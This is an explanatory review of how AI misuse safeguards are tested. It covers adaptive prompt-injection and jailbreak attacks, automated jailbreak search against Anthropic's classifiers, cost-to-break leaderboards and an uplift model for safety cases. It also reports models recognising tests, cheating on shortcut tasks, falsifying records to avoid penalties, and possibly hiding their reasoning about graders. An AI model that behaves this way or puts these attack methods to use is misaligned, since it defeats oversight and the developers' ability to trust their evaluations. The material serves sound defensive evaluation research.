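| Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel every case tried, MELON 95% |

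The defences had looked much stronger in fixed tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the ready-made attacks in a standard benchmark, and the reported figure for MetaSecAlign on the same benchmark was 2%. The adaptive figures don't show how the 12 defences rank, or whether PIGuard is the best of them, because the researchers tested most defences on the benchmark from each defence's original paper.

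All the attacks followed the same general procedure of trying an input, scoring the response and revising, but the method of revision differed. Gradient-based methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes would help. In reinforcement learning, a second language model proposes attacks and learns from the ones that score well. The search-based method keeps the most promising candidates and has a language model vary them. In the fourth method, people revised the attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest in which more than 500 participants produced hundreds of successful attacks, including 265 against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

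With images, programs that needed little compute had beaten people at finding attacks, but here people did better. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while each scenario was broken by at least one person in a large crowd. Most participants may well have failed at most scenarios. For a public product, the crowd's result is arguably the relevant one, since a person who finds a working attack can tell others.

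The defences trained on known attacks are perhaps the most instructive failure. Their resistance mostly didn't carry over to new attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same thing happened with image classifiers. The only training that made those classifiers meaningfully robust generated fresh attacks against them as they learned, and even then they resisted only the type of attack used in training.

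The study's implications for commercial products are less clear. Most of the 12 defences are research proposals, although Model Armor is a Google product. The team attacked each defence mainly on its own, but they report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters. They tested whether each defence could be beaten, and say explicitly that they were not studying how hard it was. So the results discredit the near-zero figures as measures of robustness, but they don't measure how much harm the defences prevent. Nasr and colleagues think that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

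### How much comes from adapting, and how much from trying again?

A smaller study had reached a similar conclusion some months earlier. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two types of AI agent and bypassed every defence, with success rates consistently above 50%. They report that these rates were higher than those of ordinary attacks on agents with no defence.

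That comparison changes both the defence and the attack, so it doesn't show that the defences made things worse. The adaptive attacks might have done even better against undefended agents. To measure what a defence contributes, a tester has to use equally strong attacks with and without it, which is the counterfactual comparison again. Nasr and colleagues come closer to this with Data Sentinel. Their attack performed about as well against it as it would have against a model with no defence, which suggests that the defence contributed almost nothing against that attacker.

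In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how many successful attacks a one-shot test misses. They had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacking model could see the defender's earlier replies and change its approach, while the defender treated each message as a fresh conversation. Between 0 and 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first turn, compared with between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds.

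Some of that increase may come from repetition alone. At a 1% success rate per message, 15 independent tries would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. To separate learning from persistence, a test could give a second attacker the same 15 messages but hide the replies. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, because real users can both learn and persist, and a test that stops after one message misses both.

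In the same benchmark, results depended heavily on the attacker and the goal of the attack. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a single red team probably finds only some of the weaknesses. Overall, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded at similar rates, 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario the rate was 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. Those two figures come from only about 15 runs each, and the interval for Opus is 36 to 80%, but it doesn't overlap with the interval for GPT-5.4. An average across scenarios could therefore hide a serious weakness in the one a developer cares about most.

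### Are these attackers stronger than real ones?

A developer might object that nobody attacks a real product this way. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. When they attacked filters, they gave their search program the filter's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. Real attackers also risk losing their accounts, and many will give up after a few refusals.

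This is a good objection to reading "95%" as the share of real attacks that would succeed, but a weaker objection to the tests themselves. The people in the contest had only limited information and feedback, and they still found a way through in every case. Against MELON, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy helped, but not much. Jain and colleagues used language models as attackers, which suggests that persistent, varied attacks no longer require much human skill or patience.

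Security designers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how the system works, because designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy can fail everywhere at once. This argument is strongest where a single successful attack would be catastrophic. It is weaker for everyday fraud, where a defence that stops most people is worth having even if experts can beat it. Similarly, Rando and colleagues report that some researchers think complex systems may be secure enough even if they offer only probabilistic protection.

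How much the objection matters depends on who does the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 of 1,000 would-be misusers are casual and 50 are skilled, and that a filter stops 99% of the casual ones and none of the skilled ones. The filter stops about 94% of misusers, but if each skilled misuser does 100 times as much damage as a casual one, it prevents only about 16% of the damage. A developer can learn something about the casual group from a fixed test and about the skilled group from an adaptive test, but can't substitute either result for the other. Many attackers will fall between the two groups, which is why some developers also try to measure how much effort it takes to break a safeguard.

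### What a sound adaptive test needs

Much of this disagreement would be easier to settle if every report stated its threat model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who see its numerical scores, and those who see only its answers. A safeguard on a closed commercial model mainly faces people who see only answers, but the developer's staff or a thief who copies the model would see far more. The report should also define a successful attack. Rando and colleagues note that a model will often repeat harmful text if a user supplies it and asks for it back, and this reveals no meaningful new weakness.

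Within that threat model, the testers should know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red teams details of every defence in the system, and that academics who propose a defence try to break it themselves, since they are often best placed to find its weak points. Any good reasons a developer has for keeping details from the public don't apply to testers it has hired.

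A report of a success rate should also state the budget, whether in messages, hours, computing power or money. The figures from Jain and colleagues would support opposite conclusions depending on whether the budget is one message or fifteen. Ideally the report would show how success rises as the budget grows, because a rate that levels off is much more reassuring than one still climbing when the budget runs out.

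Testers then have to show that their attack works at all. An attack can fail against a protected model because the protection is good or because the attack is bad, and the image researchers often confused the two. A simple check is to run the same attack on the model without the safeguard. If it fails there too, its failure against the safeguard is not evidence that the safeguard works. Even when a competent attack fails, a better one may exist. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

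Grading the answers is hard. Nobody can read many thousands of them, so researchers usually have another AI model judge which ones are harmful. Rando and colleagues list several ways this goes wrong. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless, which makes a safeguard look worse than it is. An attack that gets a harmful answer from the model may also cause the judge to miss the harm, which makes the safeguard look better than it is. A developer could even build the judge into the product and block every answer it flags as harmful. The product would then get a perfect score by definition, even if the judge missed some harmful answers. Nasr and colleagues addressed the problem by checking their successful attacks by hand. People can also make mistakes, since someone without expertise can't easily tell whether dangerous-looking instructions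 would work.

Finally, the test has to count the harmless requests that the safeguard turns away. Nasr and colleagues found that filters couldn't catch many of the successful attacks without also flagging far more innocent text. *Gandalf the Red*, which draws on 279,000 attacks from a public game where players try to trick AI systems, argues for modelling attackers and legitimate users separately. It found that some defences make a model less useful even when they block nothing, which a count of refusals would miss. For instance, extra safety instructions can change how the model answers everybody.

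Few published tests do all of this, and some of it is difficult for outsiders. Companies update their models without announcing it, so an independent team may not be able to tell which version it attacked or repeat the result a month later. OpenAI asks for some of the same things in its guidance on trustworthy third-party evaluations. It says evaluators should state which claim a test supports, such as how well a safeguard resists a particular attack, and share the evidence that the result is valid. That includes checking whether the model refused in ways that obscure what the test was meant to measure, or earned credit through a shortcut.

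### Test requests that look nothing like misuse

Even a well-graded test will mislead if its requests are unrealistic. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), who work at the data company Labelbox, examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test refusals. More than 5,700 papers cite these collections or their main offshoots. Golchin and Wetter found that the requests rely heavily on openly incriminating language. A typical one might ask how to "commit identity theft" or how to do something "without getting caught". They argue that even a minimally competent criminal would rarely write this way, and that the wording seems designed to set off a refusal.

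The collections also contain many near-duplicates. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-copies of another request at a similarity threshold of 0.95, where 1 means identical. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique. Golchin and Wetter found that nearly 94% of a same-sized sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was unique at that threshold. HarmBench has far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, at 16%, against 3.5% in its comparison sample. A model that has learned to refuse one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, so a score based on 520 requests may reflect only a few dozen separate tests.

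To see how much the wording mattered, Golchin and Wetter had a language model remove the incriminating language from the requests but keep the harmful purpose and details. They then gave both versions to ten models. An AI judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer was unsafe and practical.

| Collection | Average success, original wording | Average success, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
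| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The result isn't limited to the two collections used to design the rewriting method, because it also appeared on StrongREJECT, a later collection that builds on earlier ones but wasn't used in the design. The models tested included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which had reputations for safety but are no longer the newest.

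Differences this large make it hard to defend a low score on AdvBench as evidence of safety against anyone who words their requests carefully. It is less certain that the rewritten requests resemble real misuse. Golchin and Wetter wrote them to avoid refusals, so the experiment is partly another adaptive attack. The grading also depends on an AI judge, with the weaknesses that Rando and colleagues describe, and an answer to a rewritten request may be less useful to a criminal than an answer to the original. Some real misusers are surely blunt, particularly those acting on impulse, and the old collections may be a reasonable test of how a model treats them. Comparing the collections with logged misuse would show how common blunt misusers are, and developers are in the best position to do this.

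### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may also recognize unrealistic requests as tests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists being "recognizable as tests" among the weaknesses of prompts that people or models write for evaluation. If a model is more careful when it thinks somebody is checking, it will refuse more often in tests than in use.

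This ability to recognize tests can emerge without anyone intending it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, worked with the evaluation group Apollo Research to look back at the training of OpenAI's o3 model. During a stage meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. Chinese models seem to be developing the same awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months their test awareness rose from almost nothing to near the level of American models.

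The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they spot a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an AI agent must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use, so these tests made the models look more dangerous than they were.

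Hsu and Arnesen favour the explanation that models guess what a test is for, and sometimes guess wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken purpose. In an experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its score. Telling it the correct purpose raised the score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. For example, an agent that believes the test is about finishing the job might ignore a warning that it would heed in ordinary work.

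*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The newer model's result fits the finding that the perceived purpose is what counts, despite an apparent contradiction, because the added line hints that the test is about behaviour as well as announcing a test. The comparison used only one task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

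Refusals of harmful requests matter most for safeguards against misuse, and test awareness also appears to affect them in different directions in different models. *Do LLMs comply differently during tests* describes experiments that suppressed a model's awareness of being in a test. One model then became more willing to help with harmful requests, but the post reports that test awareness makes some models more cautious and others more compliant. A developer therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting the same amount from every score and has to measure it for each model.

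Published figures don't always show how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic reported signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of which way those choices went, or by how much. The objection seems right, because the audit overstates how well the model behaves in use if the model behaved better in those transcripts, and understates it if the model behaved worse, as OpenAI's agents did.

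Training away a model's awareness of graders and oversight may only hide it. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, a model can falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between the end of ability training and release, the model's bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and its written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still have thought about the graders but stopped writing it down. The researchers say they can't yet tell which.

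It is still unclear how much this problem affects safeguards. Most of the evidence is about how agents behave, and less is about whether models refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is the most exposed safeguard because it relies on the model itself to refuse. A separate classifier that only labels text seems less likely to change its labels because it detects a test, though it can still fail on unfamiliar requests.

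Building tests from real use is one promising remedy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, describes taking conversations from a recent product, removing identifying details, and using their opening parts to see how a new model would behave. This should make the test more representative and harder for the model to recognise as a test. It helps less against attackers who learn, because conversations from an old product can't include the attacks people will devise against a new safeguard. OpenAI seems to accept that no single method is enough. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), it uses fixed tests for known risks, alongside monitoring in training and deployment and audits in which testers look for failures.

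## What does it show when testers find no way through?

If a red team attacks a safeguard many times and never succeeds, attacks of that kind probably don't succeed often, and a short calculation can put an upper bound on their success rate. Suppose every try has the same chance p of getting through and no try affects another. The chance that n tries all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

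After 3,000 failed tries, the bound is 0.1%. Popular AI products have many millions of uses. If 5 million of those are attacks, a success rate of 0.1% means 5,000 successes. If only one use in 10,000 is an attack, 5 million uses contain 500 attacks, and the expected number of successes is at most 0.5. A developer that expects 5 million attacks and wants to show that no more than one would succeed needs about 15 million failed tries. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 3,000 failed tries aren't enough to show that.

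### Attackers who search and share

The calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts are independent and resemble real attacks. In practice, testers repeat themselves. A team that sends 3,000 variations on a dozen ideas has tested something closer to 12 attacks than to 3,000, and the bound after 12 failures is above 20%.

Real attackers also learn from failures and share what works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one possible attack in 10,000 works. A red team that tries 3,000 of them at random has a 74% chance of finding nothing. Once the product is public, somebody will probably find a working attack within a few tens of thousands of tries. If that person posts it online and the developer doesn't notice, anyone who reads the post may succeed nearly every time. The red team's bound of 0.1% was correct for random tries but doesn't apply to people who copy a known success.

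Dangerous groups seem to share techniques. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. When people can reuse an attack, its average success rate matters less than how long it takes someone to find it first and how quickly the developer fixes the vulnerability.

### The record of one safeguard

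A good test record can change as testing continues, as it did for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the first version, describes one classifier that checks what the user sends and another that checks what the model answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about harmful and permissible content.

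Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse on most harmful requests in a subject. It invited the public to look for one and offered up to $15,000. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats in seven days. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one attack was fully universal.

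*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the company's continued testing of the first design and three successors, mostly through programs that pay outsiders for successful attacks. A "serious break" here is an attack that got detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions. A "full success" is one that got answers to all eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

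| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, retested | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system, with a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a full success. This is good news, but weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The retest of the first design produced four full successes, or about 1.1 per 198,000 attempts. In a test as short as the final one, an equally weak system would have a 32% chance of showing no full successes and about a 12% chance of showing no more than one serious break. These figures are rough because they treat attempts as independent and because Anthropic changed the rewards and questions between some of the tests. The rate of serious breaks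 did fall, though only barely between the second system and the third.

A better reason for caution is that a clean record has already been misleading once for this family of safeguards. No one fully succeeded against the two-stage system in its reward program either, in nearly three times as many attempts as were made on the final system. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

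The count of zero universal jailbreaks also depends on how "universal" is defined. The one serious jailbreak of the final system got it to answer at least six of eight questions (75%). The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it works on 75% of a larger set of requests. Under a similar rule, Anthropic might have had to report one universal jailbreak.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on a month of real traffic and found that it would refuse 0.05% of queries, so its record didn't come from refusing everything. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for the original, and compares its refusal rate with an earlier 0.38%. But the first design's rate was already down to 0.073% when it was retested, so most of that fall seems to have come before the new architecture.

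### An automated attack

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic had reported that government testers earlier used software to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one, but the new program attacked the classifier without a human-made starting point. It also worked against the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5.

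According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack on Anthropic's system cost a few hundred dollars in usage fees and took more than half a million queries. The researchers then asked new questions about biological misuse and scored the answers for specific technical detail. The average score rose from zero to about a quarter of the maximum, and to about two-thirds with basic extra prompting.

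Davies and colleagues tested the classifiers that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Anthropic's final system began its background run on that model's traffic four days later, so the attack almost certainly beat an earlier version. The attack is consistent with the final system's clean record, but it shows that thousands of hours of human effort may reveal little about a method nobody has invented yet.

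Another attack costs a few hundred dollars for somebody who already has the program. UK AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. The Institute also used accounts that the developers had exempted from bans. On an ordinary account, so many blocked requests would probably have led to a ban. The researchers still needed a simple human-made jailbreak to overcome the model's own refusals.

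Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its reward program's standard for a universal jailbreak. Both companies have since developed defences against this method. UK AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

### Time to break as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so they would all get the same pass-or-fail grade. Recording the effort each jailbreak took shows how the systems differ. The Institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The earlier model took 10 minutes because an attack that was already public worked. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

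In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours. He attributes the gains in robustness mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public competition.

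Effort can also be compared with what an attacker is willing to spend. Seven hours of expert work would put off many people who want help with a petty fraud, but it would hardly trouble a government. (Turning that comparison into an estimate of harm requires further assumptions about who the attackers are.)

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and it has several weaknesses. Another team might be faster or slower, and the same team learns from each model it attacks, so an unchanged safeguard may appear weaker every year. The 40-fold figure comes from a single pair of models. Time to break also measures only the first discovery, and the next person to use the attack may need only a few minutes.

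The time taken to find a jailbreak also doesn't show how much the attacker gains from it. Two attacks on the first Constitutional Classifiers made the model much less useful, cutting its score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% and 49%. By contrast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a universal jailbreak that barely reduced the model's cybersecurity performance. When the company turned off blocking to measure the effect, the model scored 83.0% with the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it.

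In 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that is meant to capture more of this. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to discover scores zero for ease of discovery but can still score highly on the rest. Any jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get receives the lowest rating, however easy it is to find.

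### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compares models by the dollar cost of breaking them. The team combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them drawn at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They ran the attacks on leading models from four companies, using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

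| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

For the two weaker models, the basic estimate is the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also modelled a thrifty attacker who tests each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise tries it on about 100 before relying on it. To estimate this attacker's cost, they multiply the price of a request by the average number of requests per attack and by the number of attacks needed to find one that works, with an adjustment for near-duplicates. This gives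 somewhat higher figures, between about $100 and $600 depending on the model and subject, but the same ranking.

The $14,000 figure is an estimate based on attacks that all failed. With no successes the formula would give an infinite cost, so the researchers used the rule of three to find the highest success rate compatible with that many failures, then calculated what an attacker would spend at that rate. Ten times as many failed attacks would have raised the figure about tenfold without any change to the models. The gap of more than a hundredfold between $58 and $14,000 is therefore partly due to how much testing FAR.AI did.

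Biology is an exception to the low prices. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, so Grok and Gemini have the same lower bound there as the other two. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, claims that a $58 attack on Grok worked across every subject tested. That doesn't fit the technical report, in which even the expert-chosen attacks included no universal biology jailbreak of Grok 4.5.

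The leaderboard also shows why the 3/n bound fails against skilled attackers. The random attacks and the expert's attacks used the same building blocks, but about 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. A bound based on random attacks would have badly underestimated the expert's success rate.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. Their estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the dollar figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Their automatic grader also missed 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked. If such misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would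 score about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. The tables may therefore understate the number of jailbreaks, although the researchers don't think this changes the ranking.

The largest omission is adaptive attacks, since none of the 1,500 changed in response to the model's answers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says that the test was deliberately not the hardest one possible. It suits the purpose of the group's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers should resist simple, readily available attacks with defences that other companies already use. Failing the standard is strong evidence that a developer could do better, but a developer that passes has shown only that it can block the easiest attacks.

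### What happened to the models that held

Stronger testers had already broken GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. Before launch, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best resulting attack succeeded 10% of the time at first and never after OpenAI improved the safeguards. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones reported to it, and UK AISI expects testers to find similar ones with further work.

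As it worked, UK AISI could see the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't see. The hours it spent are therefore not an estimate of how long an outsider would need. But its results do show that a huge amount of automated searching can miss what a few skilled people with good information find quickly.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak of the earlier GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that UK AISI developed one for cybersecurity in six hours. Six hours of an expert's time costs far less than $14,000 at any ordinary rate of pay. The leaderboard's lower bound applies only to its own method, and a skilled attacker may find a cheaper one.

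The publicly reported attacks on Claude Fable 5 were narrower. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted the model in June 2026 over a cybersecurity jailbreak and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic said that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, that every other model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit, and that it had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher also claimed to have broken the model, and Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information.

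These are the developer's own judgments. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks, and that companies often grade severity by rules outsiders can't see. Anthropic and OpenAI's reward programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks also bind participants to secrecy, even about problems the company has fixed. Anthropic has a more open channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. But for biology in particular, the lack of a published jailbreak is weak evidence that nobody has found one.

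### Does everything break, or has breaking become expensive?

Both are true, and people who stress one or the other often have different attackers in mind. The pessimistic reading starts from UK AISI's unbroken run of successes. OpenAI itself says universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. A group with money and patience can hire experts or develop an automated attack, and once an attack works, repeating it may be trivial. An attacker who doesn't care which model to use can also pick whichever is easiest to break. On this view, making a safeguard last seven hours instead of 10 minutes changes little.

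One reason for optimism is that most would-be misusers aren't experts. If a specialist needs seven hours, a novice will probably need far longer, and may get banned along the way. If the developer learns of a break and fixes it, attackers also have to find a new one. Timm and colleagues note that the strongest safeguards they tested followed more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, and that other companies could adopt many of the same defences.

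The optimistic reading has decent support for biological misuse of the best-protected closed models, where both the time UK AISI needed and Anthropic's tests suggest that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find. The support is weaker for cybersecurity. UK AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and often only hours to jailbreak its successor, although differences in access make it hard to infer a trend from those results.

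Newer models may be harder to break. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't measure how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new jailbreak. That time could have risen a lot or hardly at all.

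## How can a test result be turned into an estimate of harm prevented?

A safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to break may prevent a lot of harm or hardly any, depending on how many people want to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying, and how much the model would help them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these factors with the time needed to break the safeguard into a single estimate of harm per year.

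The paper's example is a developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause some kind of large-scale harm. The developer has to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. Six British industries already use safety cases, according to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). In this example, the developer must argue that the model with safeguards adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm, which might be counted in deaths or money per year. The method builds on five steps that the UK AI Security Institute recommends for evaluating safeguards, and some of the Institute's researchers helped to write the paper. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the Institute's summary for general readers, presents the method as one possible path among several.

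### Measuring the effort an attack takes

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the set from the team that builds the safeguards so that the team can't tune a filter to it. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use milder substitutes but has to justify them, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

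A red team then tries to get answers. It includes hired specialists and members of the public in a bounty program, who all earn more for getting more answers. The hired testers should not own shares in the company, because shareholders might want the safeguards to hold. The team can use anything a novice attacker could use, including jailbreaks that other people have posted or sold. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give).

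This produces a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of work. A steady climb suggests that every answer takes fresh effort, while a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise suggests that the tester found a universal jailbreak.

Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, lets them continue, and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester works for 10 hours and would have lost four accounts that each take five hours to replace, their score is 30 hours. Two thirds of that comes from the ban test, so a mistake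 there could matter more than one in the main test.

The paper's hypothetical developer also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could complete the whole set of requests before the next update, whereas a real novice might need only a few answers a day. So in the test, the developer also updates the safeguards whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests. Finally, it combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours the testers worked. Clymer and colleagues consider this last step difficult and recommend testing continuously so that less depends on it.

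### The uplift model

The developer now knows roughly how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. To turn this into harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, with these ingredients:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts in a year |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt |
| T | The time an attacker invests before giving up, which varies between attackers |
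| f_T(t) | The probability density of T, or how common each length of time t is |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after investing time t without the AI model |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unguarded (pre-mitigation) model |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the guarded (post-mitigation) model |
| r | Number of harmful requests the attacker has fulfilled |
| Q | Number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unguarded model |
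| E(r) | Total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests |

Expected yearly harm without the model is

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

where the integral runs over all times from zero upwards. It is simply an average. For each length of time, it multiplies the chance of success by the share of attackers who would invest that long. (The paper prints p_pre in this equation, evidently by mistake, since that would give the harm with the unguarded model.) With the guarded model, expected yearly harm is

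R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

and the uplift that still gets through is

U = R_post − R_none

Threat experts estimate a, D, T and p_none. They use tests of the unguarded model's abilities to estimate p_pre and Q. The red team's results supply E(r), which gives p_post through a fourth equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who works through Q requests per unit of time needs time r/Q to make r requests to the unguarded model and use the answers. Safeguards add E(r) to that time, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later. For example, if an attacker needs a month to work through 30 requests and another month to get past the safeguards, two months with the guarded model give the same chance of success as one month with the unguarded model. The reduction in harm comes from attackers who give up during the extra time.

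The safety case needs U because its claim is about the remaining risk. The harm the safeguards prevent is a different quantity, R_pre − R_post, where R_pre is the yearly harm with the unguarded model.

### A worked example

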